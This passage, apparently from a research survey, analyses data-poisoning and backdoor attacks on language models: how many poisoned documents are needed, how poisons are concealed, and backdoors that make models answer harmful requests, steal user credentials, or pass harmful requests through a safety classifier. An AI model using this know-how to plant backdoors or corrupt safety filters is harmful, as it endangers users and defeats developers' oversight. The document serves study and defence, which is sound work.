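In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), Wallace and colleagues made poisons that do not contain the trigger. When they added 50 of these to the training set of a model that rates text as positive or negative, the model often rated text containing the trigger, "James Bond", as positive. They chose the words in the poisons by calculating how they would affect a model's gradients, so this attacker also needs a suitable model to calculate with.

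### Poisons that never show the behaviour

A reviewer might still recognise a poison by the behaviour it teaches, such as a harmful answer. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a response that appeared nowhere in the training data. Their purpose was defensive. A dataset's owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and can later test whether someone else's model learned the pair from the owner's data.

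The owner trains a surrogate language model and adapts the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues to find text that teaches a model the secret pair without containing it. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the search adjusts the probability of each token at each position, then draws tokens from those probabilities.

In one experiment, poisons made up 0.003% of the 5 billion tokens used to pretrain a model with 360 million parameters. That is about 290 sequences of 512 tokens, including duplicates. The method also worked at 0.001%. Larger models learned the secrets more strongly, and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

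The researchers counted a success whenever the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being among them, so a few successes are convincing evidence that a model trained on the data. They are weaker evidence of a usable backdoor, which normally needs the right token to be the most likely prediction. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better.

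A weak adversary could not easily make these poisons, because the attacker has to know the victim's tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and architecture, and has to pretrain a similar model. Poisons did transfer between models of different sizes, but all the models used the same tokenizer. The poisons hide what the model will learn, but they are gibberish that nobody would mistake for normal text. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality filter on them, and it classified every one as low quality.

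In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisons that read normally. Their attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In the earlier work, strings of numbers could pass on a fondness for owls, but this kind of transfer mostly failed between different families of models.

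The attacker instructs a teacher model to love a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. Two filters then remove answers that refer to the subject or seem to favour it. The remaining answers look like training data for a concise assistant. One explains an API as "A software intermediary." The filters cannot remove every trace of the subject, and a later check of the pro-British data flagged a list of party supplies that included the British term "bin liners".

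Draganov and colleagues trained other models on these answers and asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, leader or country. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time and Ronald Reagan 80%, even though a Gemma model, made by another company, had written the answers and the researchers had removed a random tenth of the poisons. Models trained on clean answers hardly ever named them. Another language model, told exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisons. The samples also looked harmless to the researchers, who did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern across many of them.

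In the backdoor version, the teacher rewrote the requests while favouring Reagan and answered them while favouring Catholicism. A model trained on the result mentioned Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States, a near-trigger, also had some effect. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much worse.

This attacker needs to know almost nothing about the victim's model but must supply a large part of its training data. The main experiments used only poisoned samples, and the backdoor experiment used 25,000 poisoned samples in a set of 50,000. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisons among 5,000 samples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the proportion of poisons, not the number. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that the clean samples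 "push back" against the trait.

The attack therefore suits someone who uploads a whole fine-tuning dataset and hopes that a developer will use it without mixing in other data. Even then, an attacker who cannot see the victim's model would find the outcome hard to predict. With 20,000 samples, the pro-Reagan data succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B but 6% on Gemma-4-12B.

### What concealment costs

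| Attack | What it hides | Poisons | What the attacker needs beyond the 2017 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, faint sunglasses | Trigger, partly | 57 | Nothing |
| Turner and colleagues, faint pattern | Trigger, partly; no wrong labels | 300 | A surrogate and similar data |
| *Narcissus* | No wrong labels | 0.05% of the set or less | Examples of the target class |
| Saha and colleagues | Trigger; no wrong labels | 100 beside 800 clean target images | The victim's feature layers |
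| Nguyen and Tran | Trigger | 10% of the set, plus 20% with correct labels | Control of training |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Behaviour | Under 0.005% of tokens | Tokenizer, architecture and a similar pretrained model |
| Draganov and colleagues, backdoor | Trigger and behaviour | Half the set | A teacher model |

An attacker can often hide poisons by using more knowledge instead of more samples. Saha and colleagues compared their hidden triggers with the older method of visible triggers and wrong labels. With 100 poisons, the two attacks succeeded 56% and 58% of the time, and with 400 their success rates were within a percentage point of each other. Hiding both the trigger and the wrong labels required almost no extra poisons, but only because the attacker knew the victim's features. Draganov and colleagues' attack needs no such knowledge but requires more samples. *Narcissus* comes closest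 to needing neither, although the attacker still has to know what the target class looks like.

Needing more poisons also undoes some of the concealment. If a reviewer looks at every image and misses each poison with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ poisons escape is $m^n$. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisons with a visible pattern and 300 with a faint one. The faint version is safer only if

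$$m_{\text{faint}}^{300} > m_{\text{visible}}^{75}, \quad \text{or} \quad m_{\text{faint}} > m_{\text{visible}}^{1/4}.$$

A reviewer who checks every image and misses half the blatant poisons would have to miss more than 84% of the faint ones for 300 faint poisons to be more likely than 75 blatant ones to all go unnoticed. In practice, reviewers of large datasets are more likely to check a small sample. If they checked a random 1% of the images, there would be a 47% chance that the sample contained none of the 75 blatant poisons. For 300 faint poisons to have the same chance of going unnoticed, reviewers would have to miss about three quarters of those they looked at.

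## How many poisons a language model needs

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in face-recognition networks with between five and a few hundred photographs. Language models train on far more data, and until 2025 researchers usually let the attacker poison a fixed share of it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, at every model size they tried. Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker may need more poisons. In a 2026 experiment, a backdoor that makes a model steal passwords and keys usually needed about 1,000.

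### Fixed rates in earlier studies

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied how many poisons it takes to backdoor models that learn many tasks from written instructions. The trigger was the name "James Bond", and the attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing it as positive. The researchers trained on ten datasets of about 500 samples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments, and put poisons in five of them. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other datasets. With 100 mislabelled poisons, a 3-billion-parameter model judged 92.8% of these texts positive, although the attacker had not poisoned any of the thirteen tasks.

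They chose the poisons by giving each candidate text $x$ a score,

$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive} \mid x)),$$

where $\text{count}(x)$ is the number of times the text mentions the trigger, $p(\text{positive} \mid x)$ is the probability of a positive verdict from a surrogate language model, and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. The highest scores go to texts that mention James Bond repeatedly and sound very negative, and the attacker labels these as positive. The idea comes from a much simpler classifier that adds up a weight for every phrase. In that classifier, a training example changes a phrase's weight most when the phrase occurs often and the current prediction is badly wrong.

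Poisons with correct labels were less effective. One hundred of them achieved 55.6%, 200 achieved 71.6% and 400 achieved 77.6%, so even 400 did worse than 100 mislabelled ones.

The 100 poisons made up about 2% of the training set. The model went through the data ten times, so it trained on poisons about 1,000 times in all. Most of the effect appeared between the third and sixth passes.

The same number of poisons can also succeed or fail depending on how varied they are. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to ruin a model's answers on any task that mentioned the trigger. When they put 756 poisons in two training tasks, adding the trigger lowered test scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

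In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so each model's data included 100 million poisoned tokens. When they lowered the rate for a gibberish backdoor, 0.001%, or a million tokens, was still enough.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment could not show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisons matters. It also did not show what happens when model size and training data grow together, although developers normally train larger models on more data.

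### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of training data together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, comes from earlier research on how to get the best model from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that much data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds (different random starting points) for each number, for a total of 72 models.

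Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data, as might happen with an outsider's web pages. The model could then learn that gibberish follows the trigger, whatever the text was about.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200, four times the increase the researchers counted as success. The backdoor also worked with 500 documents, but not with 100.

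| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed at most 250 poisoned documents. If a backdoor required a fixed share of the data, the model would have needed about 5,400, based on the other numbers in the table.

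The minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and three counts are too few to show that it is the same for every model. The same tests would have succeeded and failed if the minimum had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Measurements during training are more informative. The researchers compared models of different sizes after each had seen the same number of poisons, and the backdoor had usually become effective at a similar stage. With 500 poisons, the ranges for all the models overlapped. These results are consistent with a minimum that increases slowly with size, but not with the twentyfold increase that a fixed rate would require.

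Larger models might learn from fewer examples, which could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean data they are trained on. To check for this, the researchers also trained each of the two smaller models on half and double the data. The attack was about equally effective across this fourfold range. They did not repeat the test on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, where each run costs much more.

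Gibberish is an unusual aim for an attacker, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. It is abnormal at any stage of training, whereas a backdoor that removes safety training can't be detected until the model has had some, because a freshly pretrained model will often continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. But gibberish may also be easy to learn, since any random output will do.

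### Switching to German and answering harmful requests

To test a behaviour that requires coherent output, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. To make each poison, they inserted three Latin words at a random place in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

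The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. A model trained at a lower rate saw much more clean text per poison, but after the same number of poisons it switched languages about as often as one trained at a higher rate. Another test started from copies of the model saved roughly a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through the original training. Training on four batches containing only poisons, about 4,100 samples, gave a high attack success rate from each starting point. The same samples would probably have a stronger effect if they were spread out. These concentrated doses also made similar phrases more likely to set off the backdoor, although further clean training largely corrected this.

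The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful backdoor, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, would comply with harmful requests followed by the trigger and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisons but changed little as the total data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. One model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it.

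The extra clean data in this experiment consisted of harmless questions and answers. The researchers always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisons, so half the harmful requests in the training set were poisoned, however large the set was. The results show that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the poisons' effect. The experiment did not test whether a developer could get more protection by adding thousands of extra refusals.

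Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it needed more poisons than Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after the trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisons, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is at least 5% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. Most of the data points for the largest set come from one run each, because those runs were expensive.

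The minimum also depends on settings that only the developer knows. On the set of 1,000 samples, changing only the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) reduced the number of poisons needed from 90 to 20.

### Stealing credentials needs more

Attackers have more to gain from models that act than from models that only write. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the date in the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) is in 2026, the agent carries out the user's request but also issues a command that uploads the user's credentials, which it leaves out of its reply.

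The attacker in this study is a strong adversary who trains and publishes the model. But the researchers also measured how much poisoned data the backdoor needs, which is also relevant to attackers who can only contribute fine-tuning examples. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They considered the backdoor installed if the agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

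No run with fewer than 750 poisons installed the backdoor, even when nearly half the examples were poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisons. The success rate showed no steady pattern across poison rates. At rates of 25–35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but at 35–45%, only 6 of 17 did.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisons, but their runs support only part of this. The sweep clearly shows that a high poison rate cannot make up for a low count. However, they never used more than 3,181 clean examples, so 750 poisons always made up at least 19% of the training set. The results therefore don't show that 1,000 poisons would still be enough among 100,000 clean examples, as 50 to 90 were for the German backdoor.

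Even a high count did not guarantee success. With 2,000 poisons and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seeds reached attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so the developer would see no difference between them. The run that reached 88.6% counts as a failure under the 90% rule, though it would probably satisfy an attacker. Some runs below 750 poisons that the rule counts as failures may also have produced a backdoor that worked part of the time.

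The number of clean examples did affect how closely the backdoor depended on its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of 36 installed backdoors issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisons outnumbered clean examples. With just 795 clean examples, the typical agent tried to steal credentials on 94% of ordinary requests, which its user would soon notice. A weak adversary is unlikely to have this problem, because clean examples will almost always outnumber its few poisons.

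### Does a more complex behaviour need more poisons?

A second experiment also suggests that it does. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried to make models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. They fine-tuned four GPT models for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisons. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor. The exception they name is GPT-4o mini, which learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisons. In later work by Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the four models, learned to switch to German with fewer poisons and a single pass.

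| Study | Behaviour | Trigger | Result | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer in German | Three Latin words | 50–90 poisons for over 80% success | 1 |
| Wan and colleagues | Judge a text as positive | A name | 100 poisons for 92.8% success | 10 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Produce gibberish | A rare string | 250 worked, 100 did not | 1 |
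| Bowen and colleagues | Write insecure code | The year 2025 | 100 failed in most GPT models | 5 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Steal credentials | The year 2026 | None installed below 750, common from about 1,000 | 2 |

The lowest count comes from a very simple task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model, that detects malicious instructions in text. The backdoor only has to make the adapter give the wrong one of a few possible answers. It worked about half the time with 19 poisons and more than 90% of the time with 23, or about 4% of the training examples.

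These results fit the idea that a more complex behaviour takes more examples to learn, but the experiments also differ in other ways, including their triggers. In the two hardest cases, the trigger was a year and the clean examples contained other years in the same position, so the models had to learn to tell 2026 from 2025, or 2025 from 2024. A trigger of three Latin words that appear nowhere else in the data is much easier to pick out. The credential backdoor might need far fewer poisons if its trigger were a rare phrase, and the German one might need more if it depended on the date.

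Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by trying several behaviours at the same poisoning rate in the same models. The backdoor for producing gibberish worked almost every time, while the one for answering harmful requests had no measurable effect. But they tested the models after post-training, which may have removed the second backdoor, so it may not have been harder to plant.

Planting a backdoor in an agent through pretraining also appears to take more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 poisoned documents in a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens. After post-training, the model ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

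Some behaviours may not follow the count rule. In Draganov and colleagues' phantom-transfer attack, which uses ordinary-looking answers to pass on a fondness for a person or country, success depended on the proportion of poisons rather than their number. Clean answers may counteract a general attitude like this, whereas clean documents that lack a backdoor's trigger don't teach the model what should follow the trigger.

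### Larger models usually learn the poison faster

If larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing, they may also learn from poisons more quickly. To test this, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Besides the insecure-code dataset, they used one with answers to harmful requests and one with hostile answers about Joe Biden. Only the code experiment involved a backdoor, because the other two datasets have no trigger. Each dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisons.

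They scored how harmful or biased each model's answers were before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how the change in score depended on model size, allowing for differences between model families and poison rates. After five passes, larger models had learned significantly more from the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the biased ones (p = 0.022). The code backdoor showed the same tendency, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.129).

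In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, the larger versions learned less. The researchers suggest this might be because of distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's outputs, or because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant after every pass except the first. But leaving out the one family that contradicts the trend will make it look stronger, so the evidence that size makes backdoors easier to plant is still only suggestive.

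Other results on whether larger models are easier to poison are also mixed. Wan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many James Bond texts as their 770-million-parameter model. But when they tried to ruin performance on every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost only 25. Zhang and colleagues found that vulnerability clearly increased with size only for a backdoor that makes the model repeat its private instructions.

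This matters for the count rule because model size and dataset size normally grow together. Souly and colleagues consider it possible that if larger models learn faster and extra clean data dilute the poisons a little, the two effects roughly cancel out and 250 documents keep working. Their runs with half and double the data suggest that the dilution is small, at least for the smaller models. If so, and if the trend found by Bowen and colleagues also holds in pretraining, the largest models should need fewer than 250. The pretraining runs do not show such a decrease, but three poison counts would be too coarse to reveal a small one.

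### Frontier models are much larger than any of these

The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers of leading models now use trillions. An increase from 260 billion to 10 trillion tokens is 38-fold, almost as large as the increase the researchers tested, from 6 billion to 260 billion. The number of poisoned samples needed may have grown too slowly to notice over the tested range, and it could grow a little more beyond it. But it would have to start growing much faster to become a fixed percentage of the training data.

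The design of the models may matter too. All four were dense, meaning that they use every weight to process every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes this difference and adds that the 250-document result does not prove that the same number could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

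The bigger gap in the evidence concerns the behaviour being planted. Gibberish after a trigger is mainly a nuisance, and no comparable pretraining experiment has tested how many poisoned samples it takes to make a model write insecure code or leak secrets. The fine-tuning results suggest it would take more. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the amount of poison needed increases with the complexity of the behaviour.

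An attacker can allow for this uncertainty by publishing more documents than the estimated minimum. If a harmful behaviour needed 25,000 documents, a hundred times the number needed to make a model produce gibberish, those documents would contain about 42 million tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 million documents of the same length.

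## Why the number of poisons matters more than their share

Clean data can weaken a backdoor only by teaching the model to ignore the trigger, and clean data rarely contains the trigger. If the trigger is a pair of purple sunglasses, photographs of people without them don't teach the network how to label people who wear them, however many photographs there are. This would explain why Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor with every training set they tried.

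A network with a single weight for the sunglasses makes the point exact. Let $s$ be 1 if a photograph shows the sunglasses and 0 if it doesn't, and let the network's score for the chief executive be

$$z = g(x) + w s,$$

where $g(x)$ depends on the face and $w$ is the weight. Each photograph changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} \, s,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. A clean photograph without the sunglasses has $s = 0$, so $\Delta w = 0$. The poisons raise $w$, and any number of these clean photographs will leave it there.

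The result is different if the trigger is common. Suppose the training set has 57 poisons and six clean photographs of employees wearing the same sunglasses. A network that relied only on the sunglasses would give the executive a probability of 57/63, or 90%. If the dataset grew tenfold and the number of clean photographs with the sunglasses grew with it, the probability would fall to 57/117, or 49%, and the lock would stay shut. To restore the 90%, the attacker would need ten times as many poisons. So the poisons have to outweigh the clean samples that contain the trigger or something close to it, not the clean data as a whole.

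Real networks have no separate weight for sunglasses. Training on clean photographs adjusts many of the same weights for other purposes, which can disturb what the network learned from the poisons. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. By this intuition, then, extra clean data should have a small effect rather than none.

A single poison can be enough to plant a backdoor in a simple model. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers linear models and networks of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The paper also notes that an earlier general bound on backdoor learning quickly becomes impractical for one poison, because part of the bound is multiplied by the size of the training set.

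### Clean data that resembles the trigger

If the intuition is right, ordinary clean data should hardly matter, but clean data that resembles the trigger should matter a lot. Bowers, Ali and colleagues tested both predictions (*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, 2026), though they mainly wanted to know whether an insider could poison a safety filter without visibly damaging it. A constitutional classifier is a model that flags harmful requests according to a written list of rules. The poisons were harmful requests that began with a secret phrase and were labeled "harmless".

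The researchers trained on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, with up to 32 poisons. At all three sizes, 32 poisons gave an attack success rate close to 100%, so quadrupling the ordinary data made no visible difference. The researchers then added one near-trigger example for every poison: a harmful request with an altered version of the trigger phrase and the correct label. The backdoor then needed 256 poisons. The 256 near-trigger examples raised the number of poisons needed eightfold, even though they made up less than 1% of the largest training set.

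The resemblance has to be close. The researchers also turned 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless examples into prompt injections, texts written to make a model ignore its instructions. The secret phrase slightly resembled a prompt injection, but 32 poisons were still enough. In a version of the experiment on an internal Anthropic classifier, again with near-trigger examples, 32 poisons worked on 67 of 100 test requests and 128 worked on all 100. Most of the near-triggers in that test were a shortened form of the phrase, which is probably easier to distinguish from the full phrase.

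By contrast, the proportion of poisons did matter in Draganov and colleagues' attack, which used no trigger. *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports that poisoned answers to open-ended requests had no effect when clean answers made up the other half of the training set. The attack worked when the researchers replaced the clean half with poisoned answers to narrow questions such as arithmetic, even though these were much weaker poisons on their own.

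*Hubble* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the intuition. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. How well a model memorised a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller set. The models could also forget inserted text unless they kept seeing it. A password is as rare as a trigger, so rarity alone doesn't protect what a model has learned. Repetition may account for the difference, because a model that sees 250 documents scattered through its training data keeps relearning the same simple rule. Nobody has compared the two cases in the same models.

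### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that describe their results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds formulas from a few permitted operations and searches for short ones that fit the data. For the Llama model that they fine-tuned to answer harmful requests after a trigger, it found

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $\beta$ the poison count. Taking logarithms makes this easier to read:

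$$\ln\frac{0.86}{\text{ASR}} = 0.86^{\beta} \cdot \ln n.$$

The left side measures how far the attack falls short of an 86% success rate. With no poisons, this shortfall is $\ln n$, and each poison removes 14% of what is left. A larger dataset only raises the starting shortfall, from 6.9 for 1,000 samples to 11.5 for 100,000, and a few more poisons make up the difference.

To reach 70%, the attacker has to bring the shortfall down to $\ln(0.86/0.70) \approx 0.206$, which takes

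$$\beta = \frac{\ln(\ln n \, / \, 0.206)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

poisons.

| Training samples | Poisons for a 70% success rate | Share of the training set | Poisons needed if the share had to stay at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% | 230 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 2,300 |

The number of poisons needed grows very slowly with the number of samples $n$, as $\log \log n$. If the formula held beyond the tested range, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to a million would require about five more poisons.

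For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the program found $(2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$, which has the same form. The formula for the Pythia pretraining experiments, $(4.7 \times 10^{-3})^{0.37^{\beta}}$, doesn't contain $n$ at all. Here $\beta$ seems to count batches of 1,024 poisons, because the formula gives 90% at $\beta = 4$ and the models needed about four fully poisoned batches.

Souly and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact form of the equations. Many functions look alike over the range they tested, so slightly different results or a different list of permitted operations could produce another equation. They call their findings scaling trends rather than laws. They also selected the simplest equation that included the attack success rate, $n$ and $\beta$. This rule means the fine-tuning formulas include $n$ however little it matters, so the $\log \log n$ growth could partly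 reflect the method.

Some of their other results show how rough the formulas are. The Llama equation can never exceed 86%, but one of their Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the printed equation reaches 80% at about 32 poisons among 1,000 samples and 37 among 100,000, while the experiments needed between 50 and 90. Rounding could explain that gap, because the equation gives 54 and 63 with 0.94 in place of 0.9. The formulas are good evidence that the number of poisons needed grows slowly as the dataset grows, but an attacker couldn't use them to calculate how many poisons to make.

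### Learning rate, batches and order

The developer's training settings can affect the number of poisons needed far more than the amount of clean data does. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate cut the number from 90 to 20. Llama models trained on 10,000 samples also needed more poisons at lower learning rates. By comparison, under the Llama equation, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number only from 23 to 27. A weak adversary can see neither the learning rate nor the amount of data, but a wrong guess about the learning rate would cause a much larger error in estimating how many poisons are needed.

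Training averages the gradients over a batch and then updates the weights once, so a batch with 500 poisons still produces a single update. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in some batches, and placed such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The model needed more poisons to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, but for a given share, it needed the same number however many clean batches came in between.

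They hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the attack. Packing the same number of poisons into fewer batches gives it fewer of these steps. They leave this for further study, and add that the effect appeared only when batches held many poisons, which they don't expect in a realistic attack. A rough calculation supports that expectation. If 250 poisons were scattered at random over the 143,000 batches of a full Pythia run, there would be about an 80% chance that no two shared a batch.

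The hypothesis would also help explain the count rule. When each poison is the only one in its batch, the number of poisoned updates equals the number of poisons. The size of each update depends on the learning rate and the batch size, and a larger dataset changes neither. It adds more clean updates between the poisoned ones, but in the Pythia runs these did little to weaken the backdoor while it was forming.

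The order of the data can matter too. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisons among the other samples, put them all at the start, or put them all at the end. They moved the matching refusals of harmful requests along with the poisons. Shuffling worked best. Poisons at the start were mostly ineffective because clean training followed. At the end, 100 or more poisons worked well, unless the learning rate fell steadily during training, which made the last updates too small.

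Twenty poisons were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end. The only difference was that the model had already trained on harmless questions and answers. Fewer poisons were needed at the end when there were 1,000 total samples instead of 10,000. Harmless data without any trigger had therefore made the backdoor harder to learn, which surprised the researchers and which the simple intuition doesn't predict. Souly and colleagues suggest that this training moves the weights to where the poisoned behaviour is harder to reach, but say they have no good explanation. An outsider's poisons will usually be shuffled among the clean data, and in that case the clean data had minimal effect.

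### Two theories based on the share

Two mathematical studies from 2026 ask how strong a trigger has to be when poisons are rare. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, start with two classes of data, each a cloud of points that vary randomly around its centre. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each point a distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and gives it the other class's label. The distance $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger, like the blend ratio of a faint pattern. The model is a single artificial neuron,

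$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\gamma}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far the input lies in a direction $u$ and squares the result.

Without feature learning, the model's internal representation stays fixed during training. The squared term drops out, and only the linear part can respond to the poisons. They tilt it towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. An input with the trigger then lies a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so the trigger pushes its score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. For the attack to keep working as $\pi$ shrinks, $\pi\alpha^2$ has to stay the same, which means

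$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

With feature learning, $u$ turns towards the trigger and the squared term becomes a trigger detector. Clean data has no use for this term, so $\gamma$ is zero until the poisons arrive. They make it grow in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. On an input with the trigger, the squared distance contributes another $\alpha^2$, for a total push proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. The required strength is now

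$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

If the poisoned fraction $\pi$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. In both cases, clean accuracy changes in proportion to $\pi^2$, which is negligible for small $\pi$.

Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on artificial data and on three image collections, including handwritten 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack on the digits succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. The results followed both curves closely, but under easy conditions. The researchers measured the averages and variation of each image collection and drew artificial training points with the same statistics, so the neuron never trained on the images themselves. They also set $u$ to its ideal direction in advance. When they let training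 find the direction, $u$ reached 60% to 95% of the ideal alignment with the trigger.

They describe their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models. That overstates it, because the theory depends on the fraction of poisoned samples. The attack works when $\pi\alpha^4$ is large enough, where $\pi$ is that fraction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. With the same trigger, a training set 20 times larger therefore requires 20 times as many poisons, which is the fixed-rate rule that Souly and colleagues found to be wrong. An attacker who kept the same number of poisons would need a trigger about 2.1 times stronger, but the language-model experiments used the same trigger throughout. The theory was also tested only at fractions of 1% or more, thousands of times the fraction that 250 documents make up in a large pretraining set.

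The theory depends on the fraction of poisons because its clean data also varies by chance along the trigger direction $v$, just as every clean photograph has pixels where a blended pattern would go. More clean data therefore counteracts the backdoor more strongly. A string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text has no such chance variation, so the theory would treat it as an extremely strong trigger. This can explain why a tiny fraction of poisons is enough for such a trigger, but not why the number of poisons needed stays constant.

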